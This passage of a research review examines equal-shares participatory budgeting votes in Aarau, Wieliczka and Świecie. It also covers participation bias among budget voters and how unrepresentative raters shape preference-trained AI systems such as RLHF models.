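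Openness can raise trust even among people who lose. Fulay and colleagues showed losing participants a chart that raised their trust, though their support for the policies changed by only 0.10 standard deviations (90 per cent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.28). But the chart misleadingly showed a crowd that agreed with the decision. Losers who saw that most people shared their own view would probably have trusted the process less, and rightly so. The content of the disclosure therefore explains this result at least as well as losing does.

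### What an imagined decision leaves out

People who read a vignette, a short invented description of a decision, rarely have anything to lose from that decision. Lünich and colleagues cite a survey in which about half of Germans accepted onshore wind farms in general, but only 35 per cent accepted one within 500 metres of their home. Few people in a national sample live that close to a proposed site. The few who do are the ones who might sue to stop it, and an average over 1,205 people barely reflects their views.

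Respondents in a vignette study also judge an AI only by its description. The EU respondents read about a system that delivers optimal results, with no mention of errors or decisions it can't explain. People who live with a system learn from its mistakes and from how officials respond to them. Waldman and Martin's work, as Lünich and colleagues report it, suggests that human errors reduce perceived legitimacy more than algorithmic errors do. Other researchers have found that people stop relying on an algorithm once they have seen it make a poor choice. Responses to a description read once can't show which reaction would prevail after several budgets.

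Some newer experiments have people take part in a process before they judge it. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), each participant completes three processes in random order: a budget allocation, a discussion with four AI agents that play people with different backgrounds, and an interview after which a single model writes the policy. Participants can then compare different amounts of involvement from experience. The topics come from AI safety policy, so they still don't face the loss of a service they use.

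Finally, people may say they accept an algorithm's decisions but behave differently. The online workers whose attitudes to public algorithms stayed the same still worked less carefully under an algorithm. Residents could likewise say in a survey that they accept an AI's budget and then stop proposing projects, and only a record of what they do over several years would reveal this.

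## What happened in cities that changed their budget voting rule

Three towns counted a participatory budgeting vote by equal shares in 2023: Wieliczka, Poland, in April; Aarau in June; and Świecie, Poland, in September. Unlike most people in the survey and laboratory studies, the residents proposed the projects and lived with the results. However, researchers who developed or promote equal shares wrote most of the analyses, and some of them helped design the Aarau vote.

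### The Aarau vote

Aarau planned its first participatory budget for about a year with the universities of Fribourg and Leeds and ETH Zurich, and offered 50,000 francs for projects. In February and March 2023, people submitted 161 ideas online, against a target of 100. According to city staff's final report on the vote, *Stadtidee* (Odermatt, Good and Najdl, 2025), a municipal group then checked whether the ideas were feasible, and proposers met to improve or merge their plans. After rejections, withdrawals and mergers, 33 projects went on the ballot.

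Aarau explained the counting rule in workshops and on its website, stressing that cheaper projects would need fewer votes to win, according to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, a page on the rule developers' website. In June, 1,703 people voted online, fewer than the 5,000 the city had hoped for. About a fifth lived outside the city, because anyone over 15 with a Swiss social security number could vote. Each voter spread ten points over at least three projects. The city counted the points by equal shares and used Add1U to spend the leftover money.

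"Wild bees' paradise", the third most popular project, was not among the 17 winners. A third of voters gave it points, but it would have cost 40 per cent of the budget. The greedy rule would have funded it along with a children's studio costing another 18 per cent. For almost the same money, equal shares funded 12 other projects, averaging about 2,400 francs each. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods*, calculate that these 12 projects represented 75 per cent of voters, while the two they replaced represented 50 per cent. Five city districts had more winning projects than they would have had under the greedy rule, and no district had fewer.

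The rule may not be the only reason the money was spread so widely. Pournaras and colleagues compare Aarau with nearby Zurich, which held a similar vote in 2021 using the greedy rule. Zurich attracted only 1,804 voters from a population 19 times as large, and seven projects there lost by four votes or fewer. Publicity could easily explain the difference in turnout, since Aarau twice sent flyers to every household. But Zurich still funded 61 of its 135 projects (45 per cent), not far below Aarau's 52 per cent. Its proposals cost an average of 6.6 per cent of the budget, compared with about 14 per cent in Aarau. Zurich limited projects to 10,000 francs and divided the vote among four parts of the city, so a city can fund many small projects without equal shares.

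### Opinion before and after

Between January and March 2023, 3,592 people answered a survey that asked them to compare the two rules using a simple invented vote. Those who left an email address could take a second survey between July and September, and 808 did. The second survey showed them which projects each rule would fund based on Aarau's real ballots, asked for their opinion, then explained the rules and asked again.

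The proportion of respondents who preferred equal shares rose from 54 to 80 per cent, and the proportion who considered it the fairer rule rose from 45 to 89 per cent. Seeing the results produced most of this change, and the explanation added only about five percentage points to each figure. Because everyone saw the results first, the survey can't show how persuasive an explanation would have been by itself.

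The size of the increase is hard to interpret. Only 252 people voted and answered both surveys, about 15 per cent of all voters, and people who volunteer for two surveys probably care more about the process than other voters do. The surveys also used different examples with different winners, so someone could prefer the greedy result in the invented example and the equal shares result in Aarau without changing their mind.

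Residents had also heard the case for equal shares in the meantime. Yang and colleagues report that after the vote, the city pointed out on its website that equal shares had funded 17 projects instead of seven and that every district had received some of the money. The researchers who measured opinion had helped design the process and inspired this presentation. Nobody independent chose what residents saw, though that doesn't make their answers false. There was also no comparison town where people voted under the greedy rule and answered the same questions.

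Pournaras and colleagues stress that losing voters also came to support equal shares. Supporters of Wild bees' paradise preferred the rule and found it fairer, and on some measures losing voters favoured it more than winning voters did. But their losses were mild, since every voter had to support at least three projects and many who lost the bee project will have won another. The groups were also small. If the 252 people in the sample resembled voters in general, only about 85 of them had supported the bee project, and the researchers divided the sample into 24 combinations of winning, losing and satisfaction.

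The researchers also used people's survey answers and votes to train a model to predict who would switch rules. People who moved towards equal shares tended to be more altruistic, more willing to compromise and better represented in the result. Those who moved towards the greedy rule tended to be dissatisfied and poorly represented, and to have supported the losing bee project. The model only shows which traits go together with switching, although Pournaras and colleagues call this a causal explanation. The pattern suggests that some people judged the rule by what it had done for them.

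### The cost that residents noticed

Voters were much less positive in other answers to the same survey. Of the 252 voters, 134 (53 per cent) said they understood how equal shares calculates the winners, and 141 (56 per cent) said they understood why popular projects are hard to fund under it. Only 104 (41 per cent) thought this was fair.

This is compatible with the 89 per cent who considered equal shares the fairer rule, because that question asked people to choose between two rules, while this one asked about a single feature. A resident can think it wrong that the bees lost and still think the greedy rule would have been worse. Some of the other 59 per cent may also have been undecided rather than opposed. When the survey asked whether Aarau should use equal shares again, Odermatt and colleagues report that the average answer was 6.49 on a scale from 1 to 10, only one point above the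 midpoint. A council deciding whether to keep the rule should probably give that answer more weight than the 89 per cent.

### What Aarau built

By the end of 2024, nine of the 17 projects were complete, including film nights at the swimming pool, a public wardrobe, a boules court and a sports hall that opens on Saturday evenings. Five others had received extensions, among them a public herb garden that still needed planting and a long communal table that had been hit by bad weather and was due to return in 2025.

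The remaining three had failed. A community field had no suitable land, and a hedge and a set of public bicycle pumps proved impractical and too expensive, although the city planned to install the pumps itself. Two of the three would also have won under the greedy rule, so equal shares doesn't explain most of the failures. A more likely cause is that volunteers had to carry out their own ideas, after a feasibility check that the city considers too loose.

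By then, the city had spent 29,262 francs on projects and about twice as much, 59,247 francs, on outside support, publicity and events, not counting staff time. Odermatt and colleagues attribute part of the workload to the process being new and to the research, which required weekly meetings and two large surveys. They also found the counting rule hard to explain. Other towns could expect lower costs but would still have to teach residents an unfamiliar rule.

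In a survey of people who had proposed ideas, 94 per cent were positive about the ideas stage and 62 per cent about the vote. The percentages fit a group of only 16 people, so the difference is about five people.

### Wieliczka and Świecie

The two Polish towns divided far more money than Aarau and used approval ballots.

| | Wieliczka | Aarau | Świecie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 1,000,000 złoty | 50,000 francs | 1,070,000 złoty |
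| Voters | 6,586 | 1,703 | 2,553 |
| Projects on the ballot | 64 | 33 | 22 |
| Funded by equal shares | 30 | 17 | 17 |
| Greedy rule would have funded | 23 | 7 | 9 |

Wieliczka's vote allocated a million złoty (about €220,000) to environmental projects. The researchers who developed the equal shares rule published an analysis on the day of the vote, *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2023). Under equal shares, 18 per cent of voters got none of the projects they had chosen, compared with 28 per cent under the greedy rule. The greedy rule would also have left the southern part of the municipality without any projects.

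The analysis shows residents why particular projects lost. One proposal, a "green lesson" in the village of Mietniów, cost 50,000 złoty. Its supporters had already spent 38,700 złoty of their shares on a more popular project, 11,800 on a cheaper one and 17,000 on others. They had 49,998 złoty left, so the proposal lost by two złoty, or less than half a euro. Raising everyone's share slightly would probably have funded it, but the winning projects together would then have cost more than the budget.

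That must have infuriated the people who proposed it, but they could see exactly where their supporters' money had gone. The town also published a technical report for checking the calculation, so they could dispute any of the figures. An explanation this specific comes close to the relevant reasons that accountability for reasonableness requires. Nobody seems to have surveyed the losing proposers, so we don't know whether the explanation made them more willing to accept the result.

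Wieliczka's ballots caused a problem that the theorems don't address. Voters could mark as many projects as they liked, but half marked only one. If that project lost, the method of equal shares had no other project to spend their money on. Among people who marked at least two projects, only 9 per cent had no winning project.

Świecie responded by requiring at least three marks on each ballot, as *Świecie 2023* explains. This gives equal shares more information, but it can hurt a resident who cares about only one project. She has to mark two others, and the count may spend her share on those before it reaches her favourite. In Aarau, she could at least have given her favourite eight of her ten points.

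Świecie also barred projects with too little support for their cost. To be eligible, a project needed

votes / voters ≥ cost / (3 × budget).

Under the rule, a project costing 30 per cent of the budget needed votes from 10 per cent of voters. The rule excluded one project, which cost 48.2 per cent of the budget and needed votes from 16.1 per cent of voters but got 14.7 per cent. Projects that passed the threshold could still lose. According to Pournaras and colleagues, the second most popular project had support from 24.4 per cent of voters but lost because it would have used 36.6 per cent of the budget.

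Both Polish towns also compared the two results and would have adopted the greedy one if more voters had seemed to prefer it. This didn't happen in either town, so both kept the equal shares result.

### Adoption since 2023

The rule has spread slowly since then. Pournaras names Assen in the Netherlands and Winterthur in Switzerland as later adopters, and says equal shares will likely become the standard way to count these votes. But in May 2026, *Election Results*, the developers' list of elections that had used the rule, still contained only the three votes from 2023.

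In Winterthur, the culture committee whose voting receipts Yang and Scheurer described was dividing a foundation's money, not the city budget. The foundation's board had approved the committee as an experiment in giving up decision-making power, according to SKKG's *Zwischenbericht Kultur Komitee Winterthur* (2025). A city council might not take the same risk with tax money.

Świecie residents continued to vote on the budget after their first experience of equal shares. In 2026, Pabulib added data from two later votes with 5,915 ballots in total, an average of about 2,960 per vote, which is slightly more than in 2023. The archive's announcement doesn't include the rule used to count the later ballots, so it isn't evidence that the town kept equal shares. Pournaras and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Aarau planned to repeat its process, and Odermatt and colleagues list what should change if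 it does.

None of these sources reports a city abandoning equal shares. This is weak evidence of success, because only a few places have tried it and most of the people tracking the results support it. A town that repeated the vote for several years would be a better test, particularly if the same group of residents kept losing.

### How residents judged routine and new procedures

The Aarau survey is one of four Swiss studies of perceived legitimacy by Hänggli Fricker and colleagues.

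| Study | Participants | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Fribourg, 2020 | 90 students, giving 264 sets of ratings | Invented budget decisions by officials or by vote |
| Ehrendingen, 2020 and 2021 | 245 and then 83 residents, 67 of them in both years | The municipality's annual budget vote |
| Aarau, 2023 | 343 respondents | The participatory budget |
| Zurich, 2023 | 180 students | A fictional budget under both rules |

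In Fribourg and Ehrendingen, where people judged input, throughput and output together, a single factor explained 55 to 65 per cent of the variation in their answers. In Ehrendingen, answers about fair process almost perfectly matched this overall judgment, with loadings (roughly, the correlation between an answer and the factor) of 0.92 to 0.98. In Aarau, the factor that combined input and output explained 48.5 per cent of the variation, and the factor based on the two doubtful "throughput" questions explained 18.6 per cent.

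People in Aarau, where residents proposed projects and distributed points, apparently felt no more influential than people in Ehrendingen, where residents voted on a budget written by the local executive. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their influence on the result at 5.96 on average in Aarau and 5.84 in Ehrendingen. Acceptance was lower in Aarau, at 8.41 compared with 9.20 in the 2020 Ehrendingen survey. The towns and the survey wording differed, the Aarau respondents included people who hadn't voted, and most Ehrendingen respondents had been on the winning side. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that equal shares reduced acceptance, but they also provide no evidence that a participatory process raises it above what an ordinary vote achieves in a country with high political trust.

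People on the losing side in Ehrendingen were less unhappy in 2021 than in 2020. The 16 people who had not supported the budget rated the vote's fairness at a median of 7, compared with 9 among the 66 who had, and their acceptance at 6, compared with 9.5. The two groups' ratings of their own influence did not differ reliably. Fairness also mattered to winners. In 2020, winners who thought the process was fair rated their acceptance at an average of 10.03 out of 11, compared with 7.88 among the 12 who thought it was unfair.

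The Zurich data allowed the researchers to estimate what made students satisfied with each result:

| Influence on satisfaction | Greedy | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Money won for one's chosen projects | 1.95 | 0.88 |
| Perceived fairness | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Perceived trustworthiness | 0.35 | 0.11 (not significant) |

Hänggli Fricker and colleagues conclude that equal shares makes winning less important and fairness more important. The estimates differ in that direction, but the researchers don't test whether the differences between the two columns could be due to chance.

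Winning mattered more when money was involved. At the end of the experiment, the students voted on which rule should select the winning projects, and the choice affected their pay. With their other ratings held constant, each point by which students were more satisfied with one rule's result than the other's multiplied the odds of choosing that rule by about 2.5. Each point by which they rated one rule fairer than the other multiplied the odds by about 1.7. Differences in trust and understanding had no statistically reliable effect. Like the Aarau voters, the students seem to have chosen a rule mainly by its results.

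### What carries over to an AI-designed rule

These towns all used a published algorithm that people had invented, analysed and chosen, not a rule that an AI had written or learned. According to the University of Warsaw, Skowron, one of the algorithm's developers, credits its use in practice to the local governments that decided to adopt it. Pournaras and colleagues present equal shares as an alternative to AI-supported decision-making, which they consider still lacking in fairness and legitimacy.

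Aarau shows that residents can prefer an unfamiliar algorithm that only about half of them say they understand. A city could introduce an AI-designed rule in the same way, by publishing its winners beside those of the greedy rule. If the new rule also funded more projects in more districts, many residents would probably like it. But they would be approving only that year's results, and a learned rule without the proven guarantees of equal shares could treat a similar group quite differently the next year.

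The towns also relied on people being able to reason about the rule. Proposers in Aarau knew before writing their proposals that an expensive project would need broad support, so they could ask for less money or look for allies. Officials in Świecie could work out why single-mark ballots had caused trouble in Wieliczka and change the ballot before their own vote. A short AI-written formula might allow both if someone studied it carefully first. With a neural network whose rule nobody can state, proposers would have to guess which proposals would do well, and officials who saw a bad result could do little except retrain the network and hope for a better one.

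## Who takes part, and whether systems trained on approval inherit the gaps

A budgeting system trained on residents' votes can learn only from the residents who vote. They are usually a small minority, and in some places they are richer, whiter and better educated than their neighbours. Participation bias is the difference between voters' preferences and those of everyone affected, and training on votes can build it into the system.

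### Who votes on public money

New York's citywide budget vote, The People's Money, is open to every resident aged 11 or over, whatever their immigration status. According to the NYC Civic Engagement Commission's *Winning Ideas* (2026), 134,418 people voted in May and June 2026, slightly more than the 131,527 in 2025. The NYC Campaign Finance Board counted 2.2 million voters in the city's 2025 general election. The budget vote drew about 6 per cent as many people, although more residents were eligible.

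The NYC Civic Engagement Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) bases its description of the voters on an anonymous survey that came with the ballot, and reports a response rate of 73 per cent.

| Group | Share of respondents, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Aged 11 to 17 | about 18% |
| Women | 58% |
| Black or African American | about 30% |
| Asian | 16% |
| White | 15% |
| Learning English | 22% |
| Living in public housing | 8% |

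About a third of New Yorkers are white, so white residents seem to have been underrepresented, which is unusual for an American vote. But more than a quarter of voters skipped the survey, and 12 per cent of those who answered it withheld their race. The figures for Hispanic voters are even less certain. Their share is 28.7 per cent in the report's text and 34.3 per cent in its chart, both lower than the previous cycle's 37.6 per cent. The commission suspects that fear of deportation made immigrants reluctant to answer a government survey. If so, Hispanic residents may have voted as much as before but answered the survey less often.

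An older survey is more informative about income. The National Civic League (2017) published results from a random sample of 7,420 New York participants in 2015, when residents voted within council districts. Nearly 30 per cent of voters had household incomes of $25,000 or less, nearly 60 per cent identified as people of colour, and more than a quarter were born outside the United States.

In Chicago, by contrast, Pape and Lim's *Beyond the “Usual Suspects”?* (2019) found that budget voters were more often white, college-educated and well-off than both the local population and residents who were already politically active. The vote was therefore less representative than the politics it was meant to improve. An earlier evaluation, the Great Cities Institute's *Building a People's Budget* (2014), found that the make-up of participants varied by ward and by stage of the process. In some wards,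 but not all, participants were more representative than voters in a typical local election.

Limits on what the money could buy may partly explain the difference. Chicago's process paid only for physical works, and Pape and Lim say these did not meet the needs of less privileged residents. New York's citywide vote pays for services, and the 2026 winners include job training for immigrants and help with finding housing. The cities differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't prove that the choice of projects attracted different voters. It suggests that people may not vote because nothing on the ballot is worth their time, a problem that no rule for counting votes can correct.

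Eligibility rules also shape the electorate, as Polish records show. Pabulib lists 61,668 ballots in Warsaw's citywide vote of June 2025, in a city of about 1.9 million. Children under 13 could vote with a parent's consent, and some recorded voters were aged zero, presumably because parents voted for their babies. A family with three small children could therefore cast more ballots than a couple without any. The City of Koszalin let people vote if they were on the residents' register or held a resident's card, which excluded newcomers who had neither. In Konstancin-Jeziorna's *Budżet Obywatelski 2026* (2025), 65 of 2,352 voters cast invalid ballots. Voters could choose several projects up to a total cost of a million złoty, and a limit like that may lead some people to invalidate their ballots by mistake.

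### Paper ballots and outreach

In 2026, 122,380 New Yorkers voted on paper and 12,038 voted online. Online votes fell by about a third from 2025, while paper votes rose by 8 per cent. According to slides from the NYC Civic Engagement Commission, 8.1 per cent of the city's households had no internet access in 2020 and 24.5 per cent had no broadband subscription. A system that collected preferences only through an app would miss many people in these households, and probably many others who vote because someone hands them a ballot.

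New York puts a lot of work into handing out ballots. In 2025, the commission's 82 community partners set up 122 ballot boxes and held 183 public voting events. They also ran sessions in schools and centres for older adults, which may explain why so many voters were under 18. The ballot came in 12 languages besides English, and 31,559 people, almost a quarter of voters, used one of them. Advertising seems to have mattered less. Even if each of its roughly 17,000 clicks had led to a vote, they would have accounted for only 13 per cent of the total. The commission's *Voting* (2026) describes a similar campaign the following year with 81 partners, including an ice-cream shop that put ballot boxes in its stores.

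No comparable part of New York went without this campaign, so it's impossible to tell from the records how many of the votes it produced. The evidence from Chicago is mixed. The Great Cities Institute credits careful choice of meeting and voting places with raising turnout, while Pape and Lim conclude that outreach made the process more inclusive but couldn't overcome the other obstacles. Denia Garcia did fieldwork in the city's Rogers Park neighbourhood for more than three years and helped recruit voters outside a train station. She told the University of Wisconsin–Madison that she found pervasive distrust of the government's handling of public money, which more convenient voting places do little to address.

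### How unequal turnout enters the training target

Doherty, Pavel and colleagues (2023), in *Who is Interested in Participating in Participatory Budgeting?*, start from the point that unequal participation leads to policies that don't reflect the wider public's interests. Simple arithmetic shows how large this distortion can be in a system trained on votes.

Suppose each group in a town makes up a share p of the population, takes part at rate t, and supports a plan at rate u. The town's true support for the plan is

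Σ (p × u), summed over the groups.

A system trained to win the approval of the people who respond is aiming at something else:

Σ (p × t × u) / Σ (p × t).

Take a town that is half homeowners and half tenants, and a plan to build a car park.

| | Share of town | Turnout | Support for the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Tenants | 50% | 10% | 20% |

If voters in each group are typical of that group, true support is 45 per cent, so the town should reject the car park. But homeowners cast three quarters of the votes, and support among voters is (0.105 + 0.010) / 0.20, or 57.5 per cent. A system trained on these votes would wrongly predict that most residents support the car park. Collecting more votes in the same way would increase the system's confidence without correcting the error.

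The error equals the covariance of turnout (t) and support (u) across the population (the average of t × u minus the product of their averages), divided by average turnout. Here that is (0.115 − 0.20 × 0.45) / 0.20, or 12.5 percentage points. Low turnout therefore causes no error on average if it is equally low in every group. Doubling turnout among both homeowners and tenants would leave support among voters at 57.5 per cent, while raising only the tenants' turnout, from 10 to 20 per cent, would reduce it to 50 per cent.

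Equal shares doesn't remove the problem, because it divides the budget among the people who vote. Tenants are a quarter of the voters, so they control a quarter of the money instead of half. That is still better for them than losing every vote, as they might if the plan with the most support always won.

The standard correction is to weight each group's votes by 1/t, so that one tenant's ballot counts as much as three homeowners'. This gives the correct 45 per cent if the tenants who vote resemble those who don't. Suppose instead that absent tenants support the car park at 40 per cent, perhaps because many of them drive to work early and have no time to vote. Support among all tenants is then 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 40 = 38 per cent, and true support in the town is 54 per cent. The weighted result is still 45 per cent, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure, and the town rejects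 a plan that most residents want.

Training can add further distortion if some people give more ratings than others. A retired homeowner who rates 50 plans then has ten times the influence of a tenant who rates five, even though each counts as one participant.

### What a system learns from comparisons

Developers of chatbots rarely ask people to vote yes or no. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they show a rater two answers and ask which is better. From many such choices they estimate a score for every possible answer, and then train the model to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is

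p(a, b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))),

where u is the score. It assumes that one set of scores fits everybody.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what happens when raters' choices depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a choice but isn't in the training data, such as the rater's income. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair of answers equally likely to appear, the scores learned from these choices rank answers by Borda count, a voting method that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average.

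Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank a swimming pool first, a library second and a bandstand last, while the other 40 per cent rank the library first, the bandstand second and the pool last.

| Plan | Beats pool | Beats library | Beats bandstand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Library | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Bandstand | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The library gets the highest score, although most raters prefer the pool. That is a defensible compromise, since nobody ranks the library last. But if the developer had left out the bandstand, which nobody ranks first, the pool would have won by 60 to 40. Whoever chooses the options therefore has some control over the result. Raters also have some control, because if the pool's supporters falsely claimed to like the library least, the library's average would fall to 40 per cent and the pool would win. Siththaranjan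 and colleagues point out that raters can have an incentive to misreport in this way.

Comparisons also don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions and learns from mostly high-income customers. Most of them don't want to hear about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each low-income student and −1 point to each of the others, who find it annoying. If 80 per cent of students don't have low incomes, the average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, yet mentioning the grants loses 80 per cent of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Ranking answers by comparisons does match ranking them by average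 benefit when disagreement between raters is equally random for every answer, but that condition poorly describes rich and poor students' views on financial aid.

Even a perfectly representative sample of raters wouldn't fix this example, because the low-income students are a minority. If a town's tenants are underrepresented among the raters and also have more at stake, weights would correct only the underrepresentation. Ballots that let people spread points over projects record some of the difference in stakes, which is one reason to prefer them to comparisons as training data.

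Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, so that developers can see where raters disagree. In one test, they trained a scoring model on two sets of ratings, one for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness, without labelling which was which. The share of variation that the answers themselves could explain fell from 0.89 and 0.77 for the separate sets to 0.53 for the combined set. The method detected the conflict, but developers would still have to find out who disagreed and decide what to do about it.

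### Who rates chatbots

Most developers don't publish enough about their raters for outsiders to calculate p, t and u. An exception is PRISM, a public dataset that pairs people's ratings of chatbot answers with their age, religion, education and other details. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) extracted 57,750 comparisons from it, made by 1,394 people in several countries. Only 230 of them were in PRISM's subset meant to represent the United States. Sana and colleagues describe the usual rater pools as convenience samples, meaning whoever was easy to recruit.

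Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, chose participants more deliberately. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because the survey company's tools didn't allow it. The researchers also excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023, only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. The people who knew least about the technology therefore had no say in its rules, although it may affect them too.

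To choose among the proposals, Huang and colleagues sorted participants into groups with similar voting patterns and gave each proposal the score

Π P(agree | group), multiplied over the groups.

There were two groups, and a proposal needed a score of about 0.72 to be included. If 90 per cent of one group and 85 per cent of the other agree, the proposal passes with a score of 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.77. The car park would score 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 however many homeowners voted, because each group counts once. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cautions that the process is still a kind of majority rule. This is partly right, because a small minority inside either group could still be outvoted on everything. But no proposal could pass without at least 72 per cent support in both groups, which is much stricter than a simple majority.

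A model trained on the resulting rules showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own rules, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of how closely the model followed the rules, so these results don't show that it did what the public had asked.

### Whether different raters produce a different model

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* by training models on different people's ratings of the same material. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers on gender-related topics. Men were less likely than women to rate an answer as toxic, and Black and conservative participants rated the answers as more emotionally aware than white and liberal participants did. The researchers then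 trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group, using seven base models.

Differences between groups of raters appeared in the models trained on their ratings, but they were small. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 3.5 percentage points. Training on ratings from liberals instead of conservatives raised emotional awareness by 4.9 points, and training on ratings from white instead of Black participants raised it by 4.6. The outputs were scored by another language model, GPT-4o mini, which agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time.

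How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 15.8 points when they kept only the majority's view of each answer and 3.9 points when they kept only the answers on which all raters agreed. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. Some of the effect could come from the amount of data, because raters disagreed on 85 per cent of the answers and the filter for full agreement discards all of those. Even so, a developer who recruits a diverse group and then trains on majority verdicts may lose much of what the diversity added.

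Sana and colleagues tested sortition, the selection of people by lottery, as a remedy for gaps in who takes part. They drew a panel of 145 PRISM raters that matched American adults on seven traits, including age, education and religion. Their method maximizes the lowest chance of selection that any rater has. They then trained versions of Llama, Meta's open language model, on four sets of ratings: the panel's, those of the 230 people in PRISM's representative American sample, everyone's, and everyone's weighted by each person's chance of selection for the panel.

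To compare the models, the researchers turned the rules from Huang and colleagues' public process into 3,000 questions, and GPT-5.2 judged which answers followed the rules best. It chose the panel-trained model's answers over those of the model trained on everyone's ratings 61.8 per cent of the time. The weighted version beat the unweighted one only 52.0 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 50.6 to 53.4. Both advantages appeared in three sizes of model, and the gain from weighting was largest in the biggest model.

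Sana and colleagues attribute these gains to better representation, but that explanation is incomplete. They prove that weighting and the average panel have the same target, so if representation were the main cause, the two methods should have done about equally well. Yet the panel did far better. The researchers drew only one panel, so it may have been a lucky one. Its members also supplied only a tenth of the data, so training repeated that data many more times. Shorter training narrowed the gaps only a little, so repetition can't be the whole explanation. The panel and weighted versions also corrected for how many comparisons each rater had made, while the version trained on everyone's ratings did not. Including a panel of 145 raters chosen without quotas would have helped separate these causes, but the researchers didn't do so.

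Although the panel's quotas matched American demographics, only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States. The rest lived in Britain or elsewhere, and may not share the views of Americans in the same demographic groups.

This raises a wider doubt about whether demographic traits predict judgments well enough to be useful. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found no relevant link between raters' backgrounds and their ratings of texts. An earlier study of toxic content also found none, according to *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), which reaches the opposite conclusion from the same data. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, agreement within each demographic group was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Women disagreed with one another about as much as men did.

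Raters are only one source of a model's leanings. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared language models with human raters and found similar mismatches in models from Meta and Alibaba. It suggests the cause lies in the rating tasks or the text developers first train their models on. A city that adapted an existing language model to its residents' votes would start with whatever leanings that text had produced, even if every resident voted.

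### From chatbots to budgets

None of these experiments changed who trained an allocation system and then checked how it divided money. Researchers have shown that the choice of raters modestly affects how chatbots behave, but a similar effect on how systems allocate budgets is an inference.

The arithmetic is the strongest part of the argument, since the formula holds for any system that learns from average approval, whether it writes text or funds playgrounds. It also applies to rules that developers select by testing them on old ballots, as Thach and colleagues did, because people who never voted do not count toward a rule's score. But the formula describes only the target of training. A system may miss that target, or designers may restrict it to rules that protect minorities.

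Who takes part could matter more for budgets than for chatbots. Ali and colleagues' raters judged the same answers and had similar stakes in them, whereas tenants and homeowners want different things built in different streets, so support for a budget is more likely to depend on who turns out. DeepMind's sharing game avoided this problem within each group because every player affected by the rule could vote on it. However, its researchers recorded too little about the players to say whom they represented. If a town bought a rule trained on such players, none of its residents would have taken part in the training.

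Repeated training could also widen the gap. Suppose the town builds the car park, and disappointed tenants halve their turnout to 5 per cent the next year. Voters' support for a similar plan would then rise from 57.5 to 62.9 per cent without anyone changing their mind, and the system would treat this as growing approval. Pape and Lim warn that participatory budgeting can deepen existing inequalities when its projects don't suit poorer residents, but researchers have not yet tested whether a learning system would speed this up.

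### Correcting the bias

Outreach is the only remedy that gives the missing people a say. It works best when organisers aim it at groups with low turnout, as the tenants example shows, and New York's paper ballots and translations suggest that this is possible on a large scale. It also takes a lot of work, so a developer who wants thousands of ratings a week is unlikely to recruit people in person at places like street festivals.

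Random selection with quotas costs less because it needs fewer people. New York uses it to decide what goes on the ballot. In 2025, about 1,500 people applied for its borough assemblies, and a lottery chose 107 who reflected their boroughs' mix of age, gender, race, ethnicity and education. Over 20 hours of meetings, they reduced 437 eligible ideas to 46. Staten Islander's *NYC's The People's Money* (2026) reports that the commission convened new assemblies in January 2026. Members heard from city agencies and neighbourhood organisations before deciding, which, unlike adjusting a dataset, meant they could learn about needs they didn't share.

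But the lottery chose only among people who had applied. If the town in the example filled half an assembly with tenants who volunteered, and they resembled tenants who vote, 45 per cent of members would support the car park. Weighting gave the same wrong answer when absent tenants had different views. Quotas also cover only the traits on the list, and New York's list didn't include income.

Weighting is cheaper still, but it makes estimates less precise. If the town has 300 homeowners' ballots and 100 tenants' ballots, counting each tenant three times gives an estimate about as precise as one from 300 equally weighted ballots. The objection about legitimacy is more serious. People generally accept unequal weights in an opinion survey, but in a binding vote a homeowner could fairly complain that her ballot was worth a third of her tenant neighbour's. Training data falls somewhere between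 the two, and a city that weighted it would have to announce the weights to meet the standards of openness that the philosophers discussed earlier require. The city would also need to collect residents' personal details, which Sana and colleagues recognise as a privacy risk, and the people most afraid of the authorities may refuse to give them.

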